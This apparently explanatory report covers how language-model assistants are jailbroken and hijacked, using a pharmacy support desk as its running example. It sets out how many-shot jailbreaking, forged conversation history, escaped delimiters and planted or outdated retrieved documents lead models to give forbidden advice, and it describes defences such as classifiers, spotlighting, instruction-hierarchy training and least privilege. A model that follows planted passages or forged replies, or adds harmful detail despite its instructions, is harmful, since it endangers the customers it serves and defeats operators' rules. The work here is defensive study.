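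In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used in-context learning to overcome safety training. They filled the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently, on tasks ranging from insulting users to producing violent or deceptive content. In a test with questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models they tried, including GPT-4.

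The effect grew predictably. If n is the number of examples and P(n) is the probability of a particular harmful reply, the average result followed a power law:

−log P(n) = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and approaches zero as the reply becomes certain. C reflects how unlikely the reply is to begin with, α measures how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is the level at which the curve flattens.

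Safety training increased C but did not reduce α. The table illustrates this with invented values of α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples in the context | Probability with C = 8 | Probability with C = 16, after more safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 16 | 1 in 7 (13.5%) | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |

With one example, the extra training makes the harmful reply thousands of times less likely. But an attacker can restore any probability in the first column by using four times as many examples. Anil and colleagues found that training a model specifically to resist this attack did not prevent it when the context was long enough. Larger models learned faster from the examples, which made them more vulnerable.

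Ordinary tasks follow the same kind of power law. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to train the vulnerability away without damaging a useful ability. Modifying the prompt before the model read it worked better. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, reports that it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

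Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on probability theory. In their account, a model has a prior probability for each way of behaving, and every example in the context is evidence about which one is wanted. Training can make a bad behaviour improbable at the start, but enough examples will still bring it back. They tested this by training small models to suppress a behaviour and then restoring it with examples. Their formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

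The models in the 2024 experiments are now obsolete, but later work has found similar patterns. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) repeats the power-law result on Llama 3.1 8B. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends the idea to models that also read images. Its formula, which uses the number and share of harmful examples among other factors, accurately predicted the attack's success in contexts not used to fit it. Neither result shows how well the attack works on the largest commercial models of 2026.

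An outsider would struggle to carry out the attack at the pharmacy, because a 300-token ticket has no room for hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues used contexts of nearly 70,000 tokens in some of their tests. The examples also had to be varied. Examples that all concerned discrimination did not make the model help with deception, but examples from every harmful category except deception did. A more realistic worry for the pharmacy is that the assistant will retrieve old tickets in which staff stated doses and follow their pattern.

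### False conversation history

The basic form of many-shot jailbreaking requires software that accepts invented exchanges as part of the conversation. Chat products such as ChatGPT did not allow this, according to Anil and colleagues, but developers who called a model directly could insert such exchanges.

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) showed that a short false history can be enough to make a model break its content rules. Many AI services do not store the conversation between calls. The client, such as an app or a web page on the customer's computer, sends the whole history with each new message, and the server accepts it as genuine. A customer who controls the client can therefore add replies that the assistant never gave. If those replies suggest that the assistant has already agreed to discuss a forbidden subject, the model tends to discuss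 it. Russinovich and Salem call this the context compliance attack.

Role markers give no protection, because the server itself puts the genuine marker for an assistant's reply around the false reply. By contrast, the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied only had to look genuine to the model.

Russinovich and Salem tested 18 models on 11 forbidden tasks. They made five attempts at each task and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. Sixteen models produced forbidden content for at least some tasks. The other two, both versions of Llama 2, which was already old by then, produced none. Counting the best of five attempts makes a model look more vulnerable than a single attempt would, but they report that most tasks succeeded on the first try. They also noticed that a model deceived on one subject could become more likely to discuss related ones, though they gave no figures.

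Operators can prevent the attack by storing the history on the server or by adding a cryptographic signature that reveals any change. Storing every conversation can be expensive, so the researchers suggest signatures as a more scalable option. Neither measure works when people run the model on their own computers, because they control everything it receives.

At the pharmacy, this would normally be a case of misuse enablement, because the customer who falsifies the chat also receives the dosage advice. An outsider cannot use the method without access to that customer's client. The pharmacy may still have to explain why its assistant gave the advice, and the log will be misleading if it records the false replies as the assistant's own.

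### Retrieved documents that contain no instructions

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with anything. An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs retrieved from a store of about 20 million English Wikipedia paragraphs. They told the models to answer only from those five paragraphs and used an automated judge, Llama Guard 2, to decide which answers were unsafe.

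Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

Some retrieved paragraphs contained harmful answers, so the researchers separated the results by whether the paragraphs were safe. They classed a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if two automated judges agreed that at least one of them was unsafe.

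| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe answers far more often than safe ones did, but they made up only 5.3% of the sets. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. The weighted average is about 9.2% (0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%), and safe documents account for roughly four-fifths of that. A safe model reading safe documents could therefore still give unsafe answers. Gemma appeared to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It often refused harmless questions too, wrongly concluding that the documents didn't contain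 the answer.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training carries over poorly to retrieval systems because it mostly involves answering questions directly rather than summarising sources.

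### Whether the effect persists

Newer studies confirm that retrieval can weaken a model's safety, but they disagree about harmless documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests and gave them a tool for fetching 1,405 real web pages related to those requests. Another model scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one.

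Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25. A page of emergency instructions for fire wardens led one model to write a bomb threat it had previously refused to write. Pages on unrelated subjects did not have this effect. The answers often contained harmful details that were not on the page, and hiding the page's subject-specific words made the model refuse again. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a relevant page can activate harmful knowledge that the model already has.

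Timing also affected the average score, which was 2.66 when a model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page before the request arrived. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already started working on.

The warning pages affected commercial models less. Scores rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, which had refused nearly everything without a page. They rose by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

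Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a narrower effect. They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions and chose the documents themselves so that retrieval quality would not affect the results. When one of the documents contained the answer, every model gave more harmful answers than it did without documents. When the documents were on the right subject but lacked the answer, three models gave about as many harmful answers as they did without documents, or fewer. One gave slightly more, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave considerably more. Random documents made all five models safer, so a longer context alone did not cause the increases.

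The two studies share three models and partly agree about them. Nawal and colleagues also found that warning pages made Qwen 2.5 7B much less safe and had no statistically reliable effect on Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B. But neutral pages raised Gemma's score from 2.02 to 2.61, which is hard to reconcile with the other study. The tests used different pages, prompts and judges, and the choice of judge matters. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three automated judges on the same answers, one flagged 16.2% of the answers about fraud and another flagged 0.2%.

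*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a related test of more recent commercial models, in which the user supplied a harmful text and asked for something innocuous to be done with it. Across nine such tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in 3.5. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in only 1.9, so newer models are not always safer in this respect. However, the user supplied the text in this test, whereas in a poisoned buffer the software retrieves it, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

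The effect therefore persists in small open models, and it persisted in some commercial ones until at least 2025. Its size in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, so the providers are best placed to measure the effect.

### The dosage article

Suppose the pharmacy automatically imports leaflets from its suppliers, and an outsider gets a false one into the feed. It looks like any other help article and contains no instructions to the assistant, but it gives twice the real daily limit for a painkiller. When a customer asks how many tablets she can take, the software retrieves the article. The assistant has a direct answer from the pharmacy's own documents, but a rule forbids giving it. If the assistant gives the answer anyway, it breaks the rule and puts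 the customer at risk.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results suggest that this is the most dangerous arrangement, because the document contains the answer. Their models correctly answered between 6% and 26% of the harmful questions without documents, and between 41% and 91% when a document contained the answer. But these questions concerned crimes, weapons and self-harm, and the models had no operator's rule to follow. At the pharmacy, a clear rule in the system prompt might reduce the rate, while the model's readiness to discuss medicines might increase it.

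Now suppose there is no attacker. A pharmacist wrote the article five years ago, and nobody has updated it since the manufacturer halved the recommended limit and the pharmacy banned dosage advice. The customer asks the same question and gets the same reply. An accurate article could cause a breach too. If it contains only a warning not to exceed the recommended dose, the assistant might add a number from its own knowledge, as the models in Nawal and colleagues' tests did with other subjects.

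| Cause of the dosage advice | Attacker | NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| A customer falsifies the chat history | The customer | Misuse enablement |
| An outsider plants a false article | The outsider | Integrity violation |
| Staff leave an old article in place | None | Outside the taxonomy |
| The assistant adds a dose to an accurate warning | None | Outside the taxonomy |

Vassilev and colleagues exclude the last two cases because their taxonomy covers only attacks, and these failures involve no adversary. The pharmacy cannot sort its cases as easily because it sees the reply before it knows the cause.

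The honest explanation may well be the likelier one. Say the store contains one planted article and 30 outdated ones, and customers' questions retrieve each of them equally often. The planted article leads to dosage advice half the time, because its author wrote it to answer that question, and each outdated one does so 10% of the time. The probability that a given breach came from the planted article is then

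0.5 / (0.5 + 30 × 0.1) = 14%

These numbers are invented, but most stores of documents probably contain more neglected articles than planted ones. To find the cause, the pharmacy would have to check who added the article, when, and whether it ever matched the manufacturer's leaflet. It should withdraw the article and warn the customer without waiting to find out, since the wrong dose is just as dangerous in both cases. If the article was planted, the pharmacy also has to search for others from the same source.

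## Checking and labelling incoming data before the model acts on it

An outsider's false leaflet can reach a customer only if the pharmacy's software accepts it, indexes it and passes it to the model. The pharmacy can check the leaflet at each of these steps, and the model's developer can train the model to give less weight to outside instructions.

### Authenticating sources and restricting who can write

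Source authentication checks who sent an item, using evidence such as a login or a digital signature. If the evidence is missing or wrong, the software rejects the item or records it as unverified. The pharmacy could require customers to log in before they file a ticket and require suppliers to sign their leaflets with a cryptographic key. If an outsider without the key slipped a false leaflet into the feed, this first check would catch it.

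The pharmacy can also restrict who may add help articles, because Zou and colleagues found that a large store gives little protection once it contains planted documents. If a pharmacist has to approve every new article, the outsider must deceive the pharmacist or take over their account.

Both measures cause delays and exclude some people. An urgent recall notice has to wait for approval, and someone without an account can't report that they received a stranger's parcel.

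Authentication shows who sent a text, but not whether it is safe. The e-mail in the EchoLeak attack could have carried a valid signature from the attacker's own domain. A shop's web certificate shows that a page came from the shop, but a stranger may have written the reviews on it.

Tools from other companies are harder to authenticate. Many agents connect to them through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format and describe them to the model in text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox found an owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot independently verify the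 code. Comparing a tool with its earlier versions would seldom have exposed a malicious one, because 82% (presumably of the servers Ox had flagged) were malicious in the first version Ox saw.

### Removing hidden text

Software can work out which parts of a web page, e-mail or document a person would see on the screen and delete the rest, including comments, text in the background colour and invisible characters. This would have removed most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. The software has to do this before converting the page to plain text, because the conversion removes the markup that shows which text was hidden.

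Some hidden text is useful, however, such as the picture descriptions and button labels that web designers write for blind people's screen readers. A browsing agent may need them too. An attacker can also put a passage in small grey type at the foot of a page, where the software counts it as visible but few people read it. In a ticket, the attacker may not need to hide anything, because the assistant usually reads the ticket before any employee does.

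### Classifiers and the base-rate problem

An input classifier is a separate model that reads each incoming item and estimates how likely it is to contain planted instructions. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the item or holds it for a person to check.

The crudest check is a list of forbidden phrases. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises caution with such lists because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier recognises more variations, but its training examples limit what it can find. The EchoLeak e-mail and Choi and colleagues' forged records both got past trained classifiers. A classifier that looks for instructions would also normally let through a leaflet that states the wrong dose but contains no instructions.

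Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the pharmacy grows into a large chain that receives 100,000 messages a day, ten of them poisoned. Its classifier catches 95% of the poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags an average of 9.5 poisoned messages and about 1,000 harmless ones a day.

| | Messages | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
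| Poisoned | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 99,990 | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 |

The classifier raises about 1,009 alarms, of which 9.5 are real, and one poisoned message gets through every two days. In general, if p is the share of messages that are poisoned, s the share of poisoned messages that the classifier catches and f the share of ordinary messages that it wrongly flags, then the probability that a flagged message is poisoned is

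P(poisoned | flagged) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If a check catches 95% of poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one message in 10,000 is poisoned, then about 0.9% of flagged messages are poisoned. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 9,999 ordinary messages for every poisoned one.

If each alarm takes an employee two minutes to check, checking them all takes almost 34 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. They would also see over a hundred false alarms for every real one, and would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them properly. If the software deletes flagged messages instead, about a thousand honest customers a day get no answer.

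The classifier would have to flag only about one ordinary message in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. The chain could get close to this by sending every flagged message to a second classifier with the same error rates. If the two made mistakes independently, about 19 alarms a day would remain, nine of them real. But the second classifier would also miss some poisoned messages, so one would get through almost every day instead of every two days. In practice, classifiers tend to make similar mistakes because they learn from similar examples, so the second would probably remove fewer false alarms than that estimate suggests.

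Attacks may be rarer than one message in 10,000. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages in every million. At that rate, the same classifier would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. However, the rate on public web pages is weak evidence of how often people attack a support desk.

Blocking an item also removes the legitimate information in it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any e-mail or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked most attacks of one kind on an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but the agent then completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, compared with 61.86% for the unprotected model when it was not under attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the pharmacy from answering a customer could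 therefore plant a passage that the filter will flag.

### Marking untrusted content

Marking leaves outside text in the buffer and shows the model which parts came from outside. Microsoft calls its method spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions:

- Delimiting places a marker before and after the outside text.
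- Datamarking inserts a special character between the words throughout the text.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code that the model can read, such as base64.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write a false end marker so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted part. Datamarking is harder to escape because the software marks every word it receives, including the attacker's false marker.

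In the researchers' tests on OpenAI models that are now obsolete, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The encoding version works only with a capable model, and base64 makes a text a third longer. The other two versions add little overhead, and an operator can use them without retraining anything. David C notes that even putting outside content inside XML tags, the labelled brackets that programmers use to structure data, can help.

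Microsoft combines spotlighting, a way of marking incoming data, with hardened system prompts and a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Marking a passage does not force the model to treat it differently. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could outweigh the role marker around it, and the same may be true of other marks. If the system prompt tells the assistant to ignore all instructions in marked tickets, it also ignores customers' legitimate requests. If the prompt allows some requests, the assistant has to decide which ones, and an attacker can try to imitate an allowed request.

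### Training models to rank instructions by source

A developer can train the model to treat trusted and untrusted text differently. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI generated training examples in which lower-ranked instructions either agreed or conflicted with higher-ranked ones. They trained the model to follow the instructions that agreed, and to answer as if it had never seen the ones that conflicted. A model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore every lower-ranked instruction. After training on both kinds of example, GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more resistant to attacks, even kinds that were missing from its training.

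StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, reserves certain markers for separating instructions from data, and software around the model deletes any copies of them from incoming text. The researchers then trained models on examples containing planted instructions, in which the correct reply always answered the instruction in the trusted part. The combined defence worked well against simple attacks written by hand, but less well against attacks optimised by a program.

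SecAlign, a successor from late 2024, also shows the model what it should avoid. Each training example contains an input x with a planted instruction, a preferred reply y₊ that does what the user asked, and a rejected reply y₋ that does what the planted instruction asked. Training then reduces the quantity

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the two ratios count. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and L is about 0.69. L falls when the model makes the preferred reply more likely or the rejected reply less likely. The researchers reported success rates below 10% against attacks much more sophisticated than those in training. Meta released open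 models trained with a later version of the method in 2025.

The pharmacy rents its model, so it depends on its supplier for this defence, but it still has to choose which role to give a ticket. Planted instructions get a fairly high rank if the software presents tickets as user messages, but the model may disregard what customers ask for if tickets arrive as tool results.

Developers now generate most of the attacks used in training automatically. They run an attack tool against the model, keep the injections that succeed and retrain the model to resist them. The study covered by Help Net Security, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, suggests that the number of attacks collected is a poor guide to how well this training works. The researchers ran two tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced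 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11. Simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model on all 40 tasks, so these failure rates are higher than a random selection of tasks would give. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

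They attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the tool for finding new ones. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard injections succeeded against agents trained this way in less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than before training, so the training did not make it overcautious.

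### Checking what goes into memory

The pharmacy can justify slower and more expensive checks when the assistant saves a note than when it reads a message, because a poisoned note can affect every later job that recalls it.

| Check | What it takes in | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance label | The sources the assistant had read when it wrote the note | A stranger's claim that later passes for the customer's own wish | Planted text that arrives under the user's name |
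| Risk score | The note's wording, its source and its fit with earlier notes | Notes that add an e-mail address or change a rule | Notes that look ordinary |
| User confirmation | The user's answer to a question about the note | Notes that the user never asked for | Users who approve without reading |
| Expiry | The date of the note | Old poison that nobody has found | Attacks that succeed before the date |

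A provenance label is a mark kept with a piece of data that records where it came from and how far it is trusted. It is easy to get wrong for notes, because the assistant itself writes all of them. If the software labels a note "written by the assistant", a claim from a stranger's ticket gains the assistant's standing. A safer rule gives each note the lowest trust level of anything in the context when the assistant wrote it:

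trust(note) = min(trust(c₁), …, trust(cₙ))

This rule would give the lowest level to nearly all of the pharmacy's notes, because most come from jobs that included a ticket. The label would then no longer help to separate good notes from bad. The pharmacy could make the rule more useful by letting a customer's ticket create only certain kinds of note, such as a preference for e-mail over telephone, and only in that customer's own file.

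The label also fails against the "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft found on company websites, because the software would label their requests as the user's own. Asking the user to confirm would probably work better, because a user who only wanted a summary would be surprised to see a question about trusting the company. But the question has to show the exact note, because an assistant that paraphrases it may repeat the attacker's false account, as the programming agents did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

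A risk score has the same base-rate problem as a message classifier, since most notes are harmless. Sunil and colleagues also defended their medical records agent with trust scores, but found the threshold hard to set because the agent rejected every new record when it was too strict and missed subtle attacks when it was too loose.

Setting notes to expire limits the damage from poisoned ones that every other check has missed, but it also deletes useful ones. A pharmacy's AI assistant can safely delete a note about a customer's delivery question after 30 days, but not a note that the customer is allergic to penicillin. Allergies therefore belong in the customer's record, where a pharmacist can verify them, and not in the assistant's notes.

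### What developers claim for their newest models

AI companies publish safety test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two main tests of planted instructions. One uses GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI rewards for finding successful injections. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and reported the score, and it also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. The score may therefore be a better measure of Astra's resistance to attacks like GPT-Red's than of its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

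Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the other test. It consists of 1,810 attacks from public competitions in early 2026, covering programming, computer use and other tool use. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. The test estimates how often at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

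Anthropic uses Gray Swan's benchmark too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* also reports the result of Anthropic's own 129-scenario browser test.

The third outside source is *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its results are for k = 5, which usually means five attempts.

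| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Who ran or supplied the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | Gray Swan, published by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 5 | 7.6% (± 3.8) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser scenarios | Not given | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% | Gray Swan, published by Anthropic |
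| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | Gray Swan, published by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 2.4% (± 2.2) | PromptArmor |

Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every test that included both. Sol's rate was 3.77% on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, 27.0% on Gray Swan's test and 33.3% on FrontierBreach. OpenAI also gave both models a browsing task with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so Sol's rate does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

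The test results are much less consistent on which company's model is best. Opus 5 did better than Astra on Gray Swan's test, while Astra did better on FrontierBreach by less than the margin of error. PromptArmor's percentages are consistent with a set of 210 cases, which would put the two models only five cases apart.

Results can also differ between tests that use the same benchmark's name. Sol's rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark is 20.0% in Anthropic's chart and 27.0% in OpenAI's system card. The companies may have used different attacks or settings, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not strictly comparable. Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's chart, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that it was the least robust in OpenAI's own test.

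The zero in Anthropic's browser test is also uncertain. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample and each gave one independent result, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% could still plausibly produce a zero. Even so, the improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 is large. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked that model's browser agent in 31% of cases before Anthropic's safeguards engaged, in a test that also used 129 web environments.

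Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, calls that model the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PromptArmor's test shows no improvement over Opus 5.

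None of these figures is fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which of Gray Swan's results to publish, and OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. PromptArmor publishes its own results, but it sells security services and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

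### Whether filters are worth keeping

Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that twelve published defences, including spotlighting and StruQ, failed against attackers who adapted to them. Filters are still useful, because many attackers do not adapt. Nearly all of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed a few dozen templates, which a fairly simple filter could recognise.

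Filters also make attacks harder, even for attackers who adapt. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker that could revise its approach over 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, 8.0% of attempts succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, which included better classifiers. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average without safeguards and about 71 with the improved ones. VentureBeat reports that safeguards also cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 in programming tasks, from 7.03% to 2.09%.

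The original safeguards in the Opus 4.5 test barely helped, so an operator cannot assume that every filter works. But a good filter can block many of the attacks that would get past a robust model. Suppose the pharmacy chain's ten poisoned messages a day each have a 0.2% chance of success, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. One would succeed about every 50 days without a filter, but only about every 1,000 days with a classifier that independently catches 95% of them.

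An attacker who adapts can undo much of this protection by searching for a passage that gets past both the classifier and the model. But the search takes many attempts, and each failure gives the pharmacy another chance to notice the attack.

### Whether anyone can fix the flaw completely

In a December 2025 post on the NCSC's blog, David C argued that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because detecting attacks, marking data and training models to rank instructions all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. He supports using these techniques to make attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

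OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder. The models of 2026 resist planted instructions far better than those available when David C wrote, but this does not contradict him, because he asked whether anyone can guarantee that an attack will fail, and a low success rate does not guarantee that. He fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases. That wave peaked around 2010 and subsided only after a decade of data leaks had led to better defaults.

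He advises designing the system on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, with safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

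## Limiting what a poisoned buffer can do

If the pharmacy takes David C's advice, it designs its assistant as though an attacker had already won over the model. In the formula for a leak, the chance that the model follows a planted passage then becomes 1, which leaves

P(leak) = P(R) × P(O | R)

where R means that another customer's record is within reach and O that an outward channel to the attacker is open. The pharmacy can reduce both factors without making the model any harder to fool.

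### Withholding data

Data minimisation means giving the model only the personal data that a job needs. An assistant needs only the delivery date to tell a customer when her parcel will arrive. If the software leaves out the medicine, the address and the payment details, a planted passage cannot get those details into the reply.

For a summary of the week's complaints, the software can replace each name with a placeholder such as "customer 17" and restore the names after the model finishes. This redaction is imperfect because tickets are free text. A customer may mention a neighbour by name, and a rare medicine together with a small town can identify someone without any name.

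The software should also check the assistant's access against the rights of the person it is serving. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises that an agent's permissions should never exceed its user's and should be narrower where possible. In one example, a furniture shop's customer tries to make the support assistant return somebody else's order. The shop can ask for the customer's credentials when the assistant attempts the return, or bar the assistant from other customers' data for the whole session.

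This check fails when the user has wide access, as the administrator did in Costello's ServiceNow test. A stricter rule would also take account of who wrote the text that the assistant reads. For a job that user u starts and that includes text by authors a₁ to aₙ, it would be

access(job) = access(u) ∩ access(a₁) ∩ … ∩ access(aₙ)

where ∩ keeps only what everyone on the list may see. Under this rule, the agent that read the ordinary user's ticket could not have opened the confidential one. But the rule is expensive. A supervisor's summary of 500 tickets from 500 customers would have access to no orders at all, because no order is open to all 500. The pharmacy would have to process each ticket as a separate job and combine the results.

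The same principle applies to memory. If the system keeps separate notes for each customer, an attack like Dong and colleagues' can affect only the attacker's own file.

### Restricting tools

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its work requires. If a tool can send any text to any address, an attacker could use a planted passage to choose both the message and the recipient. The pharmacy could replace that tool with one that takes an order number and sends a standard update to the address on that customer's account. An attacker could still trigger an unwanted update but could not choose who receives it.

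Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about its work on securing agents, offers a rule of thumb for choosing which tools to allow: anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or because of an injection.

An operator can also switch off the tools a particular job doesn't need. AgentDojo's tool filter, one of the defences that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, does this before the model reads any outside text. In tests reported in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the filter cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 152 to 20. The filter cannot help when an attack needs only the tools the user's job needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent allowed only to find and move files can still move a confidential one to a public drive.

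Agents that run programs need a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. The security company Sophos describes how OpenClaw, a personal agent, can run each session's tools in a separate container. Users have to switch this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, the boundary is imperfect.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for a leak into a limit on design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

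- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.
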